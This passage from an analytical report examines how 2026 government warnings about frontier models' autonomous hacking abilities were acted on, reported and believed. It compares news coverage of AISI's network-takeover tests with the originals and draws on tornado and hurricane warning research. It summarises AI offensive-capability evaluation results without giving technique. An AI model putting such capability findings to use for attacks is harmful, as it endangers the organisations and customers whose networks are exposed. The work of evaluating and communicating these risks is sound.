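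The rule also leaves out losses to anyone but the company. If the same attack would cost customers another £4 million, protection is worthwhile for society at any risk above 0.4 per cent. At a risk of 1 per cent, the company would save money by doing nothing, and its customers would bear most of the consequences. This is the usual argument for regulation or legal liability. The British budget in autumn 2026 included a plan to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

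Finally, protection rarely works every time. If it stops a fraction *e* of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the company should act only when *p* exceeds *C*/(*e* × *L*). If it stops 40 per cent of them, the threshold rises from 2 to 5 per cent.

| Invented case, with protection costing £20,000 | Act if the yearly risk is above |
|---|---|
| Protection always works; only the company's £1 million counts | 2% |
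| Protection always works; customers' £4 million counts too | 0.4% |
| Protection stops 40% of attacks; only the company's loss counts | 5% |
| Protection stops 40% of attacks; customers' loss counts too | 1% |

A report like AISI's in December can give a careful reader reasons both for and against spending on protection. It suggests that attacks are more likely to succeed, which raises *p*, but also that some good defences stop less than people thought, which lowers *e*. For measures that would have made little difference on Zero Energy, the second effect could outweigh the first. The NCSC's emphasis on detection makes sense here because the test had no human defenders, so it gave no reason to think they are less effective than people thought. The rule also understates the case for protection at a small firm that a £1 million loss would bankrupt, because average losses over many years matter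 little to a company that closes in the first year.

### Whether organisations followed the advice

Public evidence on this is thin, and much of it comes from the bodies that gave or received the advice. The NCSC's annual report in November was discouraging. Martin reports that the agency found even attackers linked to foreign states often got in because victims hadn't installed available patches in time. Horne blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap", including running equipment that was no longer supported. In *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, Woollacott (2026) likewise stressed that firms still had to improve their basic security and that critical infrastructure organisations needed to invest much more.

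The NCSC's evidence comes mostly from victims, and organisations that patched in time are less likely to need its help. The evidence may therefore exaggerate how widely the advice was ignored, and the agency can't tell from these cases what share of all companies acted after April. It did find that many of those attacked hadn't done the basics seven months after ministers wrote to them.

Banks were more optimistic about their own readiness. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that on 22 April, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, an industry group convened by the Bank of England concluded after a meeting that the sector was "prepared" for the risks from frontier AI. Banks spend heavily on security and may have been better placed than most, but by July the Bank of England had found a significant increase in risk. Ofcom's promised check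 on operators would be better evidence than the group's statement if Ofcom published the results, because the regulator can ask for proof.

Software suppliers issued patches at record rates over the summer, and the Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month that autumn. Customers have to install all these updates, so a company that doubled its patching effort after April could still have fallen further behind.

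The British government's response is the best documented. It began testing frontier AI on its networks in a project named DROMOS, planned as a four-week pilot. Officials extended the project to live systems, where it found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities". The NCSC is also getting £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for flaws across critical infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents. The two sums together are about twice AISI's annual funding.

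The NCSC justified Cyber Shield by citing the general threat of attackers who "move at machine speed", according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. These projects followed AISI's warnings, but the published reasons for them don't mention a test.

The government could find out more about how everyone else responded by comparing the number of new Cyber Essentials certificates and Early Warning registrations in the months before and after the April letter. A rise wouldn't prove that AISI's test caused it, because newspapers were writing about Mythos Preview at the same time, but the absence of a rise would be strong evidence that the letter had failed, since certification and registration were two of the three actions requested in it. Patching is harder to count from outside, but scans of internet-facing systems can often reveal which version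 of a program is running. Repeated scans could therefore show how many organisations update within hours, as the NCSC now asks, and how many take weeks.

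## How experts, the press and the public respond

Sociologists who study floods, hurricanes and industrial accidents have a standard account of how people respond to a warning. Mileti and Sorensen set it out in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (1990), a research review written for FEMA, the US disaster agency. People hear the warning, understand it, believe it, see that it concerns them, and then decide whether to act. Along the way they look for confirmation, for example by trying another news channel or asking a neighbour.

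A warning can lose part of its audience at each of the five stages. If 80 per cent of those who reach each stage get through it, only about a third (0.8⁵) act. People don't always go through the stages in order. Lindell and Perry add in *The Protective Action Decision Model* (2012) that people consider whether the recommended measure works, what it costs and whether they trust the sender.

### Where AI warnings got lost

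In April 2026 HEAL Security, a healthcare cybersecurity news service, reposted the start of an Ars Technica article about AISI's tests of Mythos Preview. The repost includes a subheading announcing that the model had beaten The Last Ones, a simulated company network, but only one paragraph follows, and it covers the simpler capture-the-flag exercises. A hospital's security officer who didn't click through to the full article would have missed the details of the network test, which was the more important result.

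Other readers got a garbled account of AISI's findings. AISI had found that Mythos Preview could attack other people's systems, but crypto.jobs' *UK AI Safety Institute Flags Security Concerns in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Model* (2026) reported that the institute had found "potential cybersecurity vulnerabilities" in the model itself. A reader would conclude that the remedy was to avoid using Mythos, but that would not protect a company from an attacker who uses it. Daily AI Bites' *ALERT* said in its headline that "73% of Safety Tests Were IGNORED", a figure that seems to be the model's 73 per cent success rate on expert hacking tasks.

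AISI's trend estimate changed a little each time someone passed it on. The ministers' open letter turned a doubling in the length of hacking tasks into a doubling of "capabilities" every four months. Daily AI Bites then told readers that the AI systems available to attackers become "twice as capable" every four months. Task length can be measured, but nobody has defined what it would mean for a system to be twice as capable, so the last version can't be checked.

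The first warning about Mythos Preview came from Anthropic, the company that made it, so whether people believe the warning depends heavily on outside confirmation. AISI was well placed to give a second opinion because, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood pointed out, it had been running the same kinds of test since 2023 and didn't have to judge Anthropic's motives. But readers drew different conclusions from AISI's report. Willison (2026) wrote that it "backs up Anthropic's claims". Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, written for the Scottish technology site DIGIT, concluded that the answer was still uncertain.

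People can believe a warning and still think it doesn't apply to them. AISI accurately limited its April finding to small, weakly defended networks, but this made it easy for managers to exclude themselves, since few would describe their own network that way. The ministers avoided this problem with a letter that, as Quinn reported it, warned that every business in the UK must improve its defences. But a warning to every business gives no particular business a reason to think it is more exposed than the rest.

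The last stage is action. In November the NCSC was still seeing victims who hadn't installed available updates, though they may well have heard, understood and believed the warnings. The cost factor that Lindell and Perry added probably explains this better than a lack of awareness, because replacing an old system costs money this year and the attack it might prevent may never come.

### Nine news reports and the originals

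Four news reports on the April findings and five on the December findings show which of AISI's caveats reporters kept. These nine reports are a convenience sample from English-language sites, most of them specialist, so they can't show how often the press in general drops caveats.

| Report | Finding | Condition or limit in the headline |
|---|---|---|
| The Decoder | April | Networks were "weakly defended" |
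| Help Net Security | April | "Limits", unspecified |
| Quinn | April | None, but questions the danger |
| UC Today | April | None, but questions the hype |
| Zorz | December | None |
| Constantin | December | None |
| Shanklin | December | None |
| EconoTimes | December | None |
| Thesis9 | December | None |

The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* was the most faithful of the April reports. It said that the test had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that AISI had given the model network access. It also included AISI's explanation of why failing on the Cooling Tower range proved little, along with the advice to organisations. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* called the model "less effective" at complex attacks and discussed the test environment. UC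 Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* noted that the model had finished the simulated attack in only a minority of attempts.

Quinn erred in the other direction. The line under his headline says that the model "struggles more with complex, real‑world attack chains", although AISI had reported that it was the first model to finish such a simulated attack. He reported that AISI couldn't say whether the model would beat a well-defended system, but didn't explain that this was because the test network had no active defenders. He also left out AISI's advice. A reader could reasonably have concluded from the article that there was no need to act.

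In December the articles gave the caveats in the text and no longer in the headlines. Constantin put "safeguards off" in the line under the headline and mentioned the safeguards and the misconfiguration in a subheading. Thesis9 mentioned the safeguards, the missing security team and the misconfiguration in its first paragraph. Zorz listed nearly every caveat, including the Windows protections AISI had turned off, and was the only one of the five to put the NCSC's advice in the headline.

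Readers who only skimmed headlines learned much less. Shanklin's (2026) headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, gives the time of the fastest run, about a third of the median, and the line below it adds only that AISI had expected the test to last longer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) called twelve runs on one network twelve tests, which makes the evidence sound much broader than it was. The only caveat in its subheading, that a fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's last run, is probably the least important one.

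AISI shares some of the blame with journalists, because it also left the caveat out of the title of its own post. It announced there only that both Astra models had solved its hardest range, and disclosed in the introduction that the safeguards were off. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on X that the models "blew through" the tests, and Constantin used his phrase as a headline. In April AISI had chosen a neutral title, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

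Health journalism shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 British university press releases with the resulting news stories. When a release exaggerated its advice to readers, 58 per cent of the stories did too, compared with 17 per cent when it didn't. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration. But an evaluator controls the titles of its reports and its social media posts, so those are the easiest places to put a caveat.

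### Experts who doubted the warnings

The sceptics' best argument in April was that the test networks were weak, and AISI agreed that they were. Zero Energy answered much of this objection, but not all of it, because of the missing security team and the router error. Targets described as "hardened" also vary widely. In September Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, yet in AISI's tests the same model took over a hardened network in every completed run. Both results can be right because the targets were different, but a company can't tell from the word "hardened" alone which target its own network resembles.

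Another objection was that older models could do much of the same, which was true of easy tasks. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview scored about 85 per cent on apprentice-level exercises and roughly 95 per cent on beginners' ones, which put it in a leading group with GPT-5.4, Codex 5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. Its advantage appeared on long attacks, so the objection is less relevant to people who worry about the takeover of a whole network than to those who worry about individual hacking techniques.

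Some critics thought the talk of danger was mainly marketing, and compared it with OpenAI's 2019 decision that its GPT-2 model was too dangerous to release. Others suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers. Quinn cites an analysis by Tom's Hardware, which objected that Anthropic had extrapolated its "thousands" of severe flaws from fewer than 200 reports that people had checked by hand. Whether Anthropic chose those reports at random matters more than how many there were. If reviewers had confirmed 180 of 200 randomly chosen reports, the true share would probably lie between 85 and 94 per cent, however many thousands of reports there were in total. But a sample of the most promising reports would be a poor guide to the rest.

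The legal note by Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reports that many experts saw no major threat because using Mythos effectively at scale would cost so much. This argument is now weak for attacks on a single network, since ten attempts on Zero Energy would cost $1,680 at the median price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs. It remains more plausible for searching huge amounts of code for unknown flaws, where most of the effort produces nothing.

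### Experts who went further

Other experts drew stronger conclusions than AISI did. Willison shared an argument by the writer Drew Breunig, who noticed that Mythos Preview kept making progress as AISI gave it more tokens. If that continues, Breunig reasoned, defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them.

Breunig's argument rests on a rising curve from one weakly defended network, and AISI measured the curve only up to 100 million tokens. Breunig also overlooks some of the defenders' advantages. When a supplier fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update is protected, so thousands of companies can share the cost of finding flaws. Well-checked programs may also have few serious flaws left, as curl's maintainers learned when Mythos Preview found only one flaw, a minor one. But customers who don't install the update remain unprotected, and attackers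 can target them.

Dave Chismon of the NCSC gave a different reason to expect worse outcomes than the test scores suggest. According to Martin, he argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A criminal can run an agent on a stranger's network without caring much if something breaks, while a company has to protect its customers' service, get approval for changes and answer for any damage. Capability tests don't measure this difference in how fast each side can adopt the same model.

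Each of these positions implies some evidence that ought to change its holders' minds:

| Claim | Evidence that would count against it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The test networks were too weak | A model breaks into a well-run network from outside while a security team watches | Not tested; Zero Energy had no team, and the router gave models a head start |
| Older models could do much the same | Older models fail where newer ones succeed, with equal budgets | GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, but might have succeeded with more time |
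| The danger is a sales pitch | Testers with nothing to sell find the same ability | AISI did for attacks; the evidence on finding flaws is weaker |
| Attacks cost too much | Successful attacks on real companies turn out to be cheap | Cheap in simulation; no published figure for real attacks |
| The reports understated the change | Bigger budgets stop helping, or defenders adopt the models as fast as attackers | Largely unmeasured |

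In April, The Decoder proposed a simpler test: release models of this class to the public and see whether people's computers broke. Anthropic and OpenAI have since come close to running that test by releasing such models with safeguards. The NCSC has reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, but the result is hard to interpret because it attributes the rise largely to attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The test also reveals a danger only after the damage has occurred.

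### What the public wants from testing

In April, The Record ran the headline *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*, but the article's opening paragraphs describe "heightened concern" and an official letter that repeated longstanding guidance. Mileti and Sorensen concluded decades earlier that warnings very rarely make people panic, and that officials who fear panic tend to tell the public too little.

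Polls from before the 2026 warnings show strong support for checking AI models before release. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict rules. In the survey, 87 per cent said they would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before releasing them, and 9 per cent trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing regulation. Few people would oppose a requirement to "prove their systems are safe", but testers can't supply that proof, since AISI itself has written that the science is too young to certify a model as safe.

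Another British survey had less partisan sponsors, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They questioned 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 and published *How do people feel about AI?* in March 2025. Of those surveyed, 88 per cent thought it important for the government or regulators to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk to the public. More than 75 per cent wanted the government or independent regulators, not private companies alone, to oversee AI safety.

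In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults about a trade-off that neither British question mentioned. The poll, conducted for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, let respondents choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. More respondents wanted independent experts to run safety tests than wanted the government or the companies to do so.

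That preference fits the results of a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, carried out in August 2024 and published in April 2025. In it, 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly. People can want oversight and still distrust the likely overseers. They might see a tester such as AISI, which is part of a government but staffed by specialists, as either independent experts or the state, depending on how a pollster describes it.

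None of these surveys measures how people reacted to a particular warning. A pollster could test this fairly easily. One random half of the sample would see a headline about Zero Energy, and the other half would see the same headline with "safeguards off" added. Both halves would then be asked how dangerous they think the model is and what they would do about it. The difference between their answers would show how much the caveat changes people's views.

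### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Officials often worry that if nothing follows a warning, people will ignore the next one. For a while, the AI warnings of 2026 looked like false alarms. As late as 3 November, when the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, Martin noted that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase to match the number of flaws found. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a rise, which Martin said had begun in September. Attacks were therefore probably already increasing during some of the time when the warnings looked false, and people who judged them by published reports were relying on old information.

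Research on tornadoes gives the most direct evidence on false alarms, because American forecasters issue many warnings and record whether a tornado followed each one. About three quarters of the warnings are false alarms. Studies disagree about how much harm these false alarms do.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, allowing for other differences between them. Tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more where the share of false alarms was higher by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between areas). Deaths and injuries are a better measure of how people respond to warnings than survey answers are. But the researchers didn't observe anyone ignoring a warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways the analysis missed.

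Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Respondents thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they are. Their county's false alarm record was unrelated to their guesses about false alarms and didn't predict whether they took shelter. An earlier survey by Trainor and colleagues, *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), also found that people's impressions didn't match the record, but people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to report taking protective action.

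Hurricane warnings are a closer parallel to AI warnings in one respect, because acting on them is expensive. Dow and Cutter studied two storms that threatened the Carolinas in the summer of 1996. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), they found that an unnecessary evacuation for the first had little influence on people's decisions about the second. Mileti and Sorensen likewise concluded that false alarms needn't reduce later response if officials explain why the danger didn't arrive.

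*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) suggests giving people probabilities as another remedy. In its experiment, participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes wrong. They followed the advice more and made better decisions when they were given the probability of freezing. Making false alarms slightly rarer had no significant effect on either.

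Together, the studies suggest that false alarms produce a cry-wolf effect in some settings, but not always. Explaining misses and stating probabilities should help with AI warnings too, since neither remedy is specific to weather forecasting. The NCSC could have stated probabilities in December, when it judged that the latest models might compromise "a proportion" of British networks. Even a wide range would have helped companies plan and allowed critics to check the judgement.

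The size of the effect carries over much less well to AI warnings. A tornado warning covers a named area for perhaps half an hour, after which everyone knows whether it was right. A warning that a model can take over a certain kind of network has no end date and can remain true for years without an attack, so people may wrongly count it as a false alarm. Resentment also has more time to build, because installing updates within hours is a permanent job, while sheltering from a tornado ends when the storm passes.

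Most Americans get their tornado warnings from a single public agency, the National Weather Service, whereas AI warnings come from companies, evaluators, ministers and security agencies, often in the same week and about the same model. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger et al., 2015) found that people who thought the Weather Service's warnings were inaccurate trusted it less, and that people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter. If the public doesn't distinguish between the sources of AI warnings, an exaggerated claim by a company could make people trust AISI less, even if every result AISI published was correct.
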